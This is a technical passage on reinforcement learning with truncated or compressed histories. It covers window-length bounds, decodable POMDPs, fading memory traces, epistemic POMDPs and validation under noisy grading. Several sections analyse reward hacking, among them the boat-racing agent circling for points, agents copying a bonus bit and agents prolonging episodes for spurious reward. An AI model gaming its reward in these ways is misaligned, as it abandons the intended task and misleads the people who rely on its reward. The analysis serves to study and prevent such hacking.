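The bound becomes informative at h = 12, where it first falls below 20 Rmax, the most any policy can lose. By then there are already 8 million possible windows. Each extra step lowers the bound on the bias by 30% but multiplies the number of windows by four, and the overfitting bound of the last section grows almost in proportion to that number. The exponential result therefore makes short windows attractive in principle, but it only guarantees anything at lengths that are too long for a tabular learner. The belief gap is more encouraging, since a ten-step window recovers 96% of the belief on average.

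### Learning the window model from one trajectory

These bounds on the bias do not say how much data a learner needs. Jordan and Kamgarpour addressed that question in April 2026 for a learner that builds its model from counts, as in the last section, but from a single long trajectory of random actions. With high probability, and for rewards between −1 and 1, the learned policy loses at most

( 3e + 4(1 − ρ)^(h−1) ) / (1 − γ)²

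The first term is the estimation error. e is the error in the learner's estimates of its model's transition probabilities, and halving it takes about four times as much data. Earlier analyses of finite windows implied sixteen times as much. The second term is the loss from forgetting. ρ is the product of the number of states, the smallest probability of moving from any state to any other, and the smallest probability of any observation in any state. Both probabilities must be above zero.

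Unlike the proof of Theorem 3, this proof allows for windows that are not Markov, by requiring e to be at least 2(1 − ρ)^(h−1). Once e reaches that minimum, improving the guarantee requires a longer window rather than more data.

In Probe, ρ is 2 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.0025. With γ = 0.95 and e at its lower limit, the bound for a window of h steps is 4,000 × 0.9975^(h−1). The largest possible loss is 40, so the bound is uninformative until the window reaches about 1,840 steps, and the simulations used windows of one to five. Each extra step in the window also multiplies the required trajectory length by more than 14,000.

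Part of this comes from the bound being loose. Jordan and Kamgarpour define filter stability as shrinkage after every observation, and the B reading above shows that this can fail. The bound on lost reward requires only the total shrinkage over the window, which in Probe is much stronger than a factor of 0.9975 per step would give. Even given all the readings, each step carries over at most 90% of the starting state's influence. Using 0.9 instead of 0.9975 cuts the required window from about 1,840 steps to 45.

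None of these theorems covers the T-maze. The goal never changes sides during an episode, so the first stage of the update does not close the gap between an agent that saw the sign and one that did not. The second stage does not close it either, because the corridor looks the same in both cases. Jordan and Kamgarpour remark that, without some such forgetting, guarantees for finite windows seem hopeless, because the important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past. Kara and Yüksel (2021) make the related point, about control in general, that no length of memory can compensate for observations that never reveal the relevant part of the state.

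### When the last few observations settle everything

A window can also be sufficient in an environment with no randomness. One camera image shows a robot where it is but not how fast it is moving, while two or three images show both. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) calls a POMDP m-step decodable if the last m observations, together with the actions between them, always determine the hidden state. The agent does not need to know the rule that recovers the state.

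In such a problem, an agent loses nothing by using only a window of length m. Efroni and colleagues prove that the windows are Markov states and that some policy using only the window is as good as any policy using the full history. The asymptotic bias is therefore zero, and the gap in the proof of Theorem 3 closes. The T-maze is also decodable if the window is long enough to include the sign.

Decodability, however, gives no guarantee for shorter windows. Under filter stability, each extra step removes a fraction of the remaining loss. In the T-maze, extra steps don't help until the window is long enough to include the sign, when the average reward at the junction rises from 1.95 to 4. A designer who lengthens the window gradually and stops when the results no longer improve would stop before reaching that length.

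The number of samples needed for learning still rises steeply with m. A learner that treats every window as a separate state needs a number of samples proportional to (|O| · |A|)^m, where |O| is the number of observations and |A| the number of actions. With 5 observations and 2 actions, each step added to the window multiplies the number of samples by ten, as in the earlier examples.

Efroni and colleagues show that the number of samples a learner needs need not grow with the number of possible observations, which matters for camera images because they hardly ever repeat exactly. Their algorithm chooses among a given set of candidate value functions, which can treat similar observations alike, as a neural network does. The number of samples it requires grows with |A|^m, the number of hidden states and the logarithm of the number of candidates.

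Efroni and colleagues prove that the factor |A|^m is unavoidable in the worst case, because some m-step decodable problems require at least on the order of |A|^m/ε² samples to come within ε of the best reward. For example, suppose a combination lock opens only after the right sequence of m button presses and gives no sign of progress before then. The last m presses determine the lock's state, so an agent that remembers them has forgotten nothing relevant. But if it doesn't know the combination, it must still try a large share of the |A|^m sequences, of which there are about a million for two buttons and twenty presses. The difficulty is finding the right actions, and it affects an agent that gathers its own data. A learner with a fixed dataset avoids this search only if its data already contains the right sequence.

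### A memory that fades

A designer can also restrict a history without truncating it, by keeping a few selected observations from the distant past, as keyframe methods in robotics do, or by keeping a little of every observation. Eberhard and colleagues do the latter with a memory trace, a running average in which the weight of an old observation shrinks by a factor λ at every step. They represent each observation as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the observation. They prove that if λ is a fraction such as 7/8, two different finite histories never produce the same trace, so in principle the trace preserves the whole history.

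The restriction comes from limiting how sharply the agent's value estimate can change with the trace. Two histories that share their last m observations have traces at most √2 · λ^m apart, so the estimate must change sharply to treat them differently. The limit therefore makes old details hard to use, although the trace still contains them.

Eberhard and colleagues compare the two kinds of memory by capacity, which is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every value estimate the agent could learn. In their bound for learning from a fixed dataset, capacity plays much the same part as the logarithm of the number of policies in Theorem 3. For windows of length m with |Y| possible observations, the capacity is

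|Y|^m · log(V/2a)

where V is the range of possible values and a is the accuracy of the approximation (with V/2a rounded up). The factor |Y|^m appears because the learner can assign a separate value to every window.

For traces, the comparison depends on whether λ is below or above one half. If it is below, the newest observation has more than half of the total weight, so traces with different newest observations lie in separate clusters. Each cluster divides again according to the observation before, and so on, so every window has its own region. An estimate that uses an observation from m steps ago needs a steepness of about (1/λ)^m, and at that steepness the capacity bound again grows as |Y|^m. Eberhard and colleagues prove that windows and traces are equivalent in this sense exactly when λ is below one half.

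If λ is above one half, the clusters can overlap, so the agent can no longer easily distinguish every order in which recent observations came. But old observations fade much more slowly. The capacity grows no faster than the steepness raised to the power |Y| − 1, however far back the agent needs to look.

The T-maze suits this exchange because the agent needs to remember which sign it saw, but not the order of later observations. Doubling the eight-step corridor and raising λ from 7/8 to 15/16 lowers the sign's weight in the trace from 4.3% to 2.2%, so the estimate must be about twice as steep. The exponent is 3 because there are four possible observations, so the capacity bound rises about sevenfold. A window that reaches the sign must grow from 9 to 17 observations, which multiplies its capacity by 65,536. With λ = 1/2, the sign's weight after sixteen steps would be less than one part in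 100,000.

These results concern estimating the value of a fixed policy, which is easier than choosing a policy from the same data. Eberhard and colleagues also trained agents to act in the T-maze, and the agents that used traces handled considerably longer corridors than the agents that used windows.

A trace is less reliable when the intervening observations are noisy, because it averages the noise along with the signal. In Bakker's noisy maze, the digits that distinguish the two signs take random values in the corridor. After seven squares, the noise in the trace is about as large as the difference the sign makes to it, so an agent reading the trace at the junction would identify the sign only about 70% of the time, whereas a stored bit would preserve it perfectly.

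### Why limited data can create a need for memory

The arguments so far rely on the assumption that a longer memory can only add to overfitting. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), which summarises joint work with Jad Rahme, Sergey Levine and others, gives a strong reason to doubt this. It argues that limited training data makes a task partially observable even if the agent can see the task's full state.

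The main example is a guessing game in which the agent sees an image and guesses its label. After each wrong guess, the agent receives a penalty and must guess again at the same image, until it guesses correctly and the episode ends. Every image has one true label, so an agent trained on unlimited images can name it on the first guess and needs no memory. An agent trained on a limited set also learns to always guess the label it rates most likely, so if it misclassifies a new image, it repeats the same wrong answer forever.

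An agent that remembers its guesses can eliminate wrong labels one by one. Suppose there are ten labels, the agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and an episode lasts at most 50 guesses. If the agent's first choice is right on 90% of new images, an agent without memory repeats its wrong guess 50 times on the other 10%, so it loses 5 points per image on average. An agent with memory makes at most nine wrong guesses on those images, so it loses less than 1 point per image on average.

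Ghosh describes the general problem as an epistemic POMDP. Many possible environments fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere. In each episode, the agent faces one of them, drawn according to its probability given the data, and does not know which, so the environment's identity is a hidden state. Ghosh states that an agent generalises best, on average over those environments, exactly when it earns the most reward in this POMDP. The best policy may therefore use memory, act at random or seek out information, although none of these would help in the original task with unlimited data.

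This result is a problem for the division of the loss into asymptotic bias and overfitting. In the guessing game, a window of h = 1 has no asymptotic bias, because memory would be useless with unlimited data, so all 5 points of the loss count as overfitting. By the reasoning behind Theorem 3, a longer window should increase that loss, but an agent that used the longer window well would remove most of it. The result doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which is only an upper bound, but it means a designer can't assume that the shortest window without bias is the best one for a small dataset.

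How well the agent would use the longer window depends on its training. An agent that has learned the labels of all its training images makes no mistakes on them, so it gets no practice in recovering from mistakes. Ordinary training with a long history could then give the agent more opportunities to overfit without teaching it to use that history. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, approximates the epistemic POMDP by resampling the training data to produce several plausible environments. It generalised better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four tasks from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. The experiment compares two training methods, so it supports accounting for uncertainty about the environment but does not measure how much memory an agent needs.

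Random guessing can also help an agent that has no memory. If the agent can't decide between "t-shirt" and "coat", choosing at random each time finds the answer in two guesses on average, compared with one and a half if it remembers and rules out a wrong guess. Both are far better than repeating one wrong answer.

The argument also holds for a partial history. In the guessing game, a window with h = 2 includes the agent's last guess, so the agent can alternate between its two best labels. If the second choice is right on a further 6% of images, the average loss falls from 5 points to about 2. Remembering one more guess would reduce the loss further.

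The necessary window length here depends on how long a mistake takes to show. Filter stability does not determine it, because the environment's identity stays fixed throughout the episode, like the goal in the T-maze. The agent can often recover forgotten evidence, but only by repeating the mistake that produced it. In Ghosh's second example, an agent sees a whole maze from above but still gets stuck in unfamiliar mazes, because it makes the same wrong move each time it returns to the same square. With h = 2, it could notice that its last move ran into a wall, but it would need a window of thirteen observations to notice that it had walked round a loop of twelve squares.

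## Random noise and systematic error in the reward

The bounds so far measure an agent's performance by the reward it was trained on. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the bounds still limit the loss of proxy reward, but not the loss of true reward. How much the two differ depends mainly on whether the errors in the proxy average out.

### What averaging removes

The learner that François-Lavet and colleagues analyse averages the recorded rewards, so with unlimited data it uses the expected proxy reward. If the proxy is the true reward plus random error that averages zero, the agent then learns exactly what it would have learned from the true reward. Random error therefore does harm only because the dataset is finite, which Theorem 3 already accounts for, but systematic error remains in the average however much data there is.

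In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) drew this distinction and proved how bad the second case can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that any true reward may be combined with any corruption of it. Then every possible world has a counterpart in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and a different corruption produces identical observations. Any true reward an agent gains in one world is lost in the other, so its worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The theorem covers agents that remember every state, action and observed reward, so a longer history can't solve the problem either, and the designer has to assume something about the errors.

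Graders that only pass or fail an answer make random errors that don't average zero, but these are nearly as harmless as errors that do. Suppose a grader passes wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and fails right ones with probability ρ⁻. The average reward for a right answer is then J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ higher than for a wrong one, compared with 1 higher under an accurate grader. As Gupta and Joshi explain in their survey of such errors, the noise scales the learning signal by J, and right answers still get a higher average reward as long as J is positive. If the grader passes one in five wrong answers and fails one in five right ones, J is 0.6.

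Language models can tolerate a lot of this noise, though not reliably. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B's score on mathematics problems rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the grader's verdicts were reversed for 40% of the questions. With accurate verdicts, it rose to 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

Random errors can also change which behavior earns the most reward in tasks with many steps. A grader that passes one bad step in five gives an average reward of 0.2 for every useless step, so an agent that can delay the end of an episode will learn to do so to get more of this reward.

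### A third term in the loss

François-Lavet and colleagues split an agent's loss into asymptotic bias and overfitting, using one reward throughout. The version below is an extension made here, not a result from their paper. V always means value in true reward. As before, π* is the best policy with the full history, and π_∞ is what the learner would get from unlimited data with the true reward. Let ρ_∞ be what it would get from unlimited data with the proxy reward, and ρ_D what it gets from its actual dataset. Then

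V(π*) − V(ρ_D) = [V(π*) − V(π_∞)] + [V(π_∞) − V(ρ_∞)] + [V(ρ_∞) − V(ρ_D)]

The first bracket is the asymptotic bias, the middle one is the loss from optimising the wrong target (target error for short), and the last is the overfitting.

Under pure reward noise, the target error is zero because the same policy maximises both the proxy and the true reward. The target error can also be zero under some systematic errors. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered because correct answers could still earn full reward. When the checker instead rewarded wrong answers that had some easily learned property, accuracy stalled or collapsed.

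A shorter window tends to raise the first term and lower the third. Its effect on the second term depends on what the agent would need to see to exploit the error.

### An example with a cue and a marker

An agent makes two observations and then answers 0 or 1. The first observation contains a cue, which is the right answer, and eight irrelevant random bits. The second is a marker that matches the cue 80% of the time. An agent with h = 2 sees both observations, while an agent with h = 1 sees only the marker.

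The dataset holds 100 cases. In each, a grader has marked one of two answers as right, and the grader errs at random in one case out of five. The learner keeps a table with an entry for every distinct input. It picks the answer the grader marked more often for that input, and guesses if the input is new or the count is tied.

The full history has ten bits, so there are 1,024 possible inputs. Only about 12% of new cases match an input on record, usually one that occurred once. The table is right on 80% of the matching cases and half of the rest, so it scores about 0.54. With the marker alone, there are two possible inputs, each with about 50 cases. The grader's mark agrees with the marker 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the majority of marks for each input almost always agrees with the marker, and the table scores about 0.80.

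With unlimited data, the full-history table scores 1.0 and the short-window marker table scores 0.8. The full-history table starts to outscore the marker table at about 1,750 cases. Neither table has any target error. At 100 cases, the full-history table's loss of 0.46 is all overfitting, while the marker table's loss of 0.20 is nearly all asymptotic bias.

Shortening the window is a crude way to get this benefit. A table that kept the cue and the marker but dropped the eight bits would score above 0.99 from the same 100 cases. No window can drop the bits and keep the cue, because they arrive together.

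### Changing the grader and the setting

The table gives the share of right answers when one part of the example changes. The grader's random errors remain throughout.

| Setting | Full history, 100 cases | Full history, unlimited data | Short window, 100 cases | Short window, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 0.54 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Grader pays for matching the marker | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
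| Bonus of 2 for matching an early bit | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for matching a late bit | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Marker unrelated to the cue after training | 0.53 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Suppose the grader mistakes the marker for the right answer. With unlimited data, both agents learn to follow the marker and score 0.8. With 100 cases, the short window still helps by reducing overfitting, but it doesn't correct the grader's mistake. In the three-term split, the 0.2 loss is target error for the full-history agent and asymptotic bias for the restricted agent.

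Everitt and colleagues describe a well-known exploit that also seems to need little memory. An agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. If the agent can see where the boat is, it doesn't need a long history to keep circling.

Now the grader gives a reward of 1 for the answer it marks as right, and adds 2 if the answer matches the third of the eight early bits. Copying that bit earns 2.5 on average, while giving the right answer earns 1.8. The full-history agent therefore learns to copy the bit and is right only half the time. An agent that sees only the marker can't copy the bit. It gets the bonus half the time whichever answer it gives, so its best policy is still to follow the marker, and with unlimited data it scores 0.8.

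Hiding the bit from the restricted agent turns the bonus from a systematic error into random noise, which averages out given enough data. With 100 cases, the agent with the short window scores 0.73 instead of 0.80, but by 1,000 cases it is back to 0.80.

Random and systematic errors also interact. With an accurate grader, copying the bit earns more reward than answering correctly only if the bonus exceeds 1. With this grader, the bonus only has to exceed 0.6, because the random errors reduce the advantage of a right answer to J = 0.6 without reducing the bonus. A bonus of 0.7 is therefore harmful with this grader but not with an accurate one.

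With that smaller bonus, more data can also make an agent worse. The full-history table scores 0.54 with 100 cases and 0.70 with 1,000, but 0.50 with unlimited data. With few cases, the grader's individual marks outweigh the bonus, and the table mostly learns right answers. With many, the averages show that copying the bit gets slightly more reward. The overfitting term is then negative, because the table scores higher when trained on the finite dataset than on unlimited data.

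The short window protects the agent only if the bit is well hidden. Suppose the second observation also includes a faint trace that matches the bit 60% of the time. With the bonus of 2, following the trace instead of going against it raises the expected bonus by 0.4, while following the marker instead of going against it raises the expected mark by only 0.36. An agent with unlimited data will follow the trace and score 0.5 again.

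A short window can also create an exploit. Suppose an irrelevant bit appears alongside the marker, and the grader adds 0.5 for matching it. The full-history agent gains 0.6 by giving the right answer, so with unlimited data it ignores the bonus and scores 1.0. The restricted agent gains only 0.36 by following the marker, so it copies the irrelevant bit instead and its score falls to 0.5. Both agents have the same reward, but the restricted one lacks the information it needs to earn more from correct answers than from the bonus. Of the 0.5 it loses, 0.2 is asymptotic bias and 0.3 is target error.

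In the last case, the reward has no systematic error. The marker matches the cue 80% of the time in training but is unrelated to it once the agent is in use. The restricted agent has learned to rely entirely on the marker, so its score falls to 0.5. The full-history agent with unlimited data still scores 1.0 because it has learned that the cue determines the answer whatever the marker shows. With only 100 cases, the full-history agent scores 0.53 because it has hardly learned anything.

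Restricting the history generally removes exploits that need the withheld information and leaves the others in place. It can also make the agent rely more on the spurious features it still sees, because they become its best predictors of the reward. A designer using a short window to prevent reward hacking therefore needs to know which observation triggers the exploit and whether the agent can infer that observation from anything still in the window.

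### Unhackable proxies and smaller sets of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that makes part of this rule precise. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

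where J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy under the two rewards (unrelated to the J above). If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

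This assumes that the robot definitely cleans or doesn't clean each room. If it can also act at random, even the first proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, has a true value and a proxy value of 0.6. If the robot instead cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, the true value rises to 1.5 but the proxy value falls to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies has volume, meaning that it contains some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Keeping only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic does not help, because those sets still have volume.

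Skalse and colleagues prove a more favorable result for finite sets of policies, where every reward has an unhackable proxy that neither treats all the policies as equal nor ranks them exactly as the reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which must exclude the case where the policies differ along only one dimension in how often they visit each state and take each action. In that case every reward ranks the policies in order along a line, so any two rewards give either the same ranking or opposite rankings. Even with the correction, the theorem only shows that an unhackable proxy exists, and the designer's grader may not be that proxy.

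Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or optimisation. A short window limits the available policies. An agent with the full history can follow every policy that uses only the window, so shortening the window can remove pairs of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, but it can't add any.

The bonus of 2 for copying an early bit is an example. With the full history, copying the bit earns a higher proxy reward than giving the right answer, so the pair of rewards is hackable. With the short window, both values depend only on q, the probability of following the marker. The true value is 0.2 + 0.6q and the proxy value is 1.32 + 0.36q. Both rise with q, so the proxy is unhackable on this smaller set, even if the agent acts at random.

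However, an unhackable proxy does not guarantee a good agent. The grader that rewards the marker is also unhackable on the short-window policies, but the best of those policies scores only 0.8, the same as the full-history agent. The late-bit example shows the opposite gap in the definition, because a hackable proxy still produces a good agent when the agent sees the full history. The rewards are hackable with either window, since both policy sets include following the marker and copying the late bit, which the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. With the full history, the policy with the highest proxy reward is also the best one. Shortening the window removes that policy, and the agent chooses a bad one. So a restriction can make hacking more likely even when it leaves fewer ways to hack the reward.

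Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is not guaranteed to be hacked. Their results also assume that the agent sees the full state. Policies limited to a window of the history usually have no volume among all full-history policies, because they must act identically after any two histories that share a window. In that case, the impossibility result doesn't settle whether a useful unhackable proxy exists. The result does apply if the windows are Markov states and the true and proxy rewards depend only on the window and the action, because the windows are then the states of a smaller problem.

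A short window can also make the agent's model of its environment wrong, as in the T-maze with side exits, where the compressed model gave walking east too low a value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to such errors. Two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that this is unavoidable on any set of policies with volume unless the two models rank all policies the same way or one of them rates all policies equally. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable model. The paper leaves partially observable problems to future work, but its result is a reason not to treat a short window as purely a safety measure, since the window may hide a flaw in the reward and introduce one in the model.

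### Why validation on the same reward misses the problem

Choosing the window length on held-out trajectories, as François-Lavet and colleagues suggest, works when the reward has only random errors. In the example, a policy that is right with probability x agrees with the grader with probability 0.2 + 0.6x. The full-history agent with unlimited data therefore scores 0.80 on held-out marks, and the short-window agent scores 0.68. Both scores are lower than the agents' true accuracy, but the more accurate agent still scores higher.

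In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) derive this straight-line relation for classifiers with any number of classes. They also prove that label noise preserves the choice of the best candidate for every set of candidates and every dataset only when it is equally likely to turn any class into any other and mild enough that the right label remains the most common.

Errors that depend on the right answer can be enough to make a worse policy score higher. Suppose 0 and 1 are equally common as right answers, and the grader treats 0 as right in 40% of the cases where the right answer is 1 but makes no errors when it is 0. One policy is right on all of the 0s and 70% of the 1s, so its true score is 0.85. Another is right on 80% of the 0s and all of the 1s, so its true score is 0.90. On the grader's held-out marks, the first policy scores 0.77 and the second scores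 0.70.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) reach a more optimistic result in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They prove that a noisy validation set is reliable when label errors depend only on the true class and the right label remains the most likely one for each class. With 1,000 noisy held-out examples, the measured accuracy exceeds the accuracy over the full noisy distribution by more than 0.048 at most 1% of the time. But their proof assumes that the learner could choose a perfect classifier, and shows that this classifier has the highest accuracy on noisy labels. A designer choosing h usually has to compare imperfect policies, and the guarantee is much weaker for those comparisons.

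Validation on noisy labels has worked both better and worse in experiments than the theory suggests. Toner and Storkey used it to choose the depth of a decision tree when 42% of labels were wrong and the errors were asymmetric. The chosen tree was 18% less accurate on clean labels than the best one. When they used it to decide when to stop training neural networks, the results matched or beat those from a clean validation set, within the margin of error, in 93% of settings. They say their theory does not explain this success. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) reports a failure with errors that depended on the individual image. With 40% of labels wrong in both training and validation data, the worse of two classifiers scored higher on the noisy validation data. The better one scored 45.9% on the noisy labels, although its real accuracy was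 69.9%.

The neural networks in Toner and Storkey's experiments did well only while the right label was the most common one for each input. Once the noise broke that condition, validation results on noisy and clean labels diverged immediately. A systematic reward error can also break this condition, no matter how rare random errors are. With the bonus of 2 for an early bit, the grader gives the wrong answer a higher reward whenever the bit differs from the cue, which is half the time.

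Validation on held-out data then selects the full history, which is the wrong choice. With 1,000 training cases, the full-history agent earns an average proxy reward of 2.20 on new cases and the short-window agent earns 1.68, but their true scores are 0.50 and 0.80. A larger validation set only makes the wrong choice more certain. The test that Jiang and colleagues proposed for choosing between summaries would fail in the same way, because the early bit does help predict the proxy reward.

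Validation can also wrongly favour the short window if conditions change after training. With 1,000 cases and only random grading errors, the full-history agent is right on 73% of held-out cases and the short-window agent on 80%, so the designer chooses the short window. If the marker then stops tracking the cue, the short-window agent's accuracy falls to 50%, while the full-history agent would have scored 68%.

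Testing the grader itself has a similar weakness. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a learned reward can have a low error on the data it came from and still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because training moves the agent towards situations that were rare in those data. A sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case, but an error that looks small may not be low enough.

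Disagreement between graders is another possible warning sign. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when several value estimates differ or human annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The method assumes that an upper limit on the reward's error rises with disagreement. This assumption fits random errors, because annotators who make mistakes independently will disagree, but it doesn't fit a bias that all annotators share. If every grader gave the bonus for the early bit, they would agree about it, so the method would discount the harmless noise but not the bonus.

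A measurement whose errors differ from those of the training reward does reveal the problem. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting an oracle reward, meaning a trusted measure of the intended result, beside the training reward. This measure doesn't need many cases. In the example with the early bit, fifty cases with trusted answers would be enough to rank the short-window agent (0.80) above the full-history agent (0.50) more than 99% of the time. To detect a marker that stops working, those cases must also come from the conditions in which the agent will be used.

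## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary the history

The bounds on asymptotic bias and overfitting are too loose to identify the best window for a given amount of data, so François-Lavet and colleagues also looked for it by experiment. The 2019 version of their paper describes tests on small random problems and on a simulated household power system.

### Random problems

For the first set they generated 50 random POMDPs with 5 hidden states, 5 observations and 2 actions. Each state had its own observation, which the agent saw half the time; otherwise it saw one of the other four. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and depended on the state, the action and the next state. For each POMDP they drew 20 datasets at each dataset size, from 2 to 5,000 trajectories. Each trajectory was 100 steps of an agent acting at random. The learner built its model from counts, as the theorem assumes, with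 h = 1, 2 or 3. They ran each learned policy 1,000 times in the original POMDP.

With only a few trajectories, the shortest window did best, and the best window length increased with the size of the dataset. This is because longer windows leave fewer steps for each pair of window and action. Two trajectories contain 200 steps, which is about 20 per pair when h = 1 but only one for every five pairs when h = 3. Five thousand trajectories contain 500,000 steps, or about 500 per pair even when h = 3. The trade-off therefore appears at dataset sizes far too small for Theorem 3 to guarantee anything about the longer windows.

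With small datasets, the result also depended heavily on luck. In one example, François-Lavet and colleagues built 50 policies with h = 2, each from five trajectories of the same problem. In the real problem, the worst policy earned 28, the median 33 and the best 42. This spread shrank as the datasets grew.

The counting argument does not measure how much a neural network gains by treating similar inputs alike. François-Lavet and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small network. The network lost less performance on small datasets than the table of counts did, and the two did equally well with plenty of data. Longer windows still led to more overfitting than short ones. Even on the largest datasets, the network's scores varied between runs because training is partly random. Averaging the estimates of several networks reduced this variation.

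A third variant fixed the window at h = 3 and varied the training discount factor on ten larger problems, each with 8 states and 8 observations. Low discount factors did better on small datasets and high ones on large datasets, as Jiang and colleagues had found for agents that see the full state. The discount factor had a weaker effect than the window length or the neural network.

### A year of sunshine

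The second set of tests uses a simulated house with solar panels, a 15 kWh battery, and equipment that stores surplus energy as hydrogen. Every hour the agent decides whether to make hydrogen, turn hydrogen back into electricity, or do neither. It earns €0.10 for each kilowatt-hour it stores as hydrogen, pays €0.10 for each kilowatt-hour of stored hydrogen it uses, and loses €2 for each kilowatt-hour of demand it fails to meet. The agent sees the battery level and the recent history of consumption and solar production. A longer history helps because it reveals the time of day, the weather and the season, none of which the agent observes directly.

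The solar figures are real measurements from a home in Belgium, while the consumption figures are synthetic. The agent trained on one year of data, with a second year for validation and a third for the final test. François-Lavet and colleagues scored the network on the validation year after every pass through the training year, then kept the highest-scoring version. This guarded against overfitting in two ways. The selected network could come from before overfitting set in, and it could have been trained with a lower discount factor, because the discount started at 0.9 and rose towards 0.98 with each pass.

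To thin the data by a factor of 16, they split each season into 16 blocks and replaced them all with copies of one block. The agent trained for about as many steps as before, but on less than a week of distinct weather per season. They thinned the validation year in the same way, and also tried factors of 2, 4 and 8.

In the test year, long windows did better than short ones when the agent had trained on the full data, but worse when it had trained on little data. Neither the validation procedure nor a network designed for time series removed this trade-off.

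Unlike in the theorem's setting, the microgrid agent could try any action in the simulator any number of times, and only the records of weather and consumption were limited. A long window therefore let it overfit to particular sequences of sunny and cloudy hours. It could not overfit to errors in the reward, because the simulator calculated the reward exactly from the prices.

### A complete state in place of the history

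In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) restricted the agent's history differently, by replacing it with a description of the current state that makes the history unnecessary.

The simplest test is a combination lock with ten positions and two buttons. The correct button moves the lock forward one position, and the wrong one returns it to the start. The agent loses one point for every press until the lock opens. Two small neural networks were trained on the task by the same method. One received the lock's current position as input, and the other received a list of all its earlier presses. The network given the position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one given the list still couldn't open the lock after 800,000.

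The list determines the position, so the second network had at least as much information as the first. However, it received far more distinct inputs, because the number of possible lists doubles with every press while the lock has only ten positions. After a wrong press, the first network is back at a position it has encountered before, but the second has a list that it has probably never encountered.

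Yuan and Xie also offer a mathematical explanation, but it probably doesn't account for the result on the lock. Their bound on the loss grows when the learning agent rarely does what the best agent would do. An agent that uses its action history has to match the best agent's entire sequence of actions, while an agent that uses the state only has to take the same action in the same state at the same step. This is usually much easier because many sequences can lead to one state. In the lock, however, an agent can only be at the tenth position for the tenth press if its first nine presses were correct, so this part of the bound is identical for both agents. A likelier explanation is that the first network can reuse what it learned before each reset.

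In their main experiments, Yuan and Xie trained language models on Sudoku, Sokoban (in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares) and Futoshiki (a number grid with "greater than" signs between some cells). One version of each model saw the starting board and a list of the moves so far, and another saw only the current board. They trained both versions briefly on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle and 0 otherwise. They made the models give each move without written reasoning, since a model that reasons in writing tends to work out the later boards for itself.

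The model Qwen3-4B solved 2.5% of Sokoban puzzles when given the list of moves and 76.1% when given the current board. On Futoshiki, it solved 0.2% with the list and 75.0% with the board. The gain was smaller on Sudoku, where it solved 92.3% with the list and 97.1% with the board.

The current board contains everything that matters for the next move, as the marked grid does in Battleship. It is therefore a Markov state, and giving a model the board in place of its history adds no asymptotic bias. Truncating the history is different, because the last few moves alone wouldn't determine where the boxes were.

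This holds only if the board is correct. In training it came from the game itself, but in the tests a second language model predicted the board after each move. Yuan and Xie prove that prediction errors add at most 2H³ε to the loss, where H is the number of moves and ε is the chance of a wrong prediction. For ten moves and one error in a thousand, this bound is 2 points out of a possible 10. The actual effect seems to have been much smaller. For a Qwen3-4B model that saw the full history as well as the current board, using real boards instead of predicted ones changed the scores by no more than two percentage points.

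### The cost of redundant history

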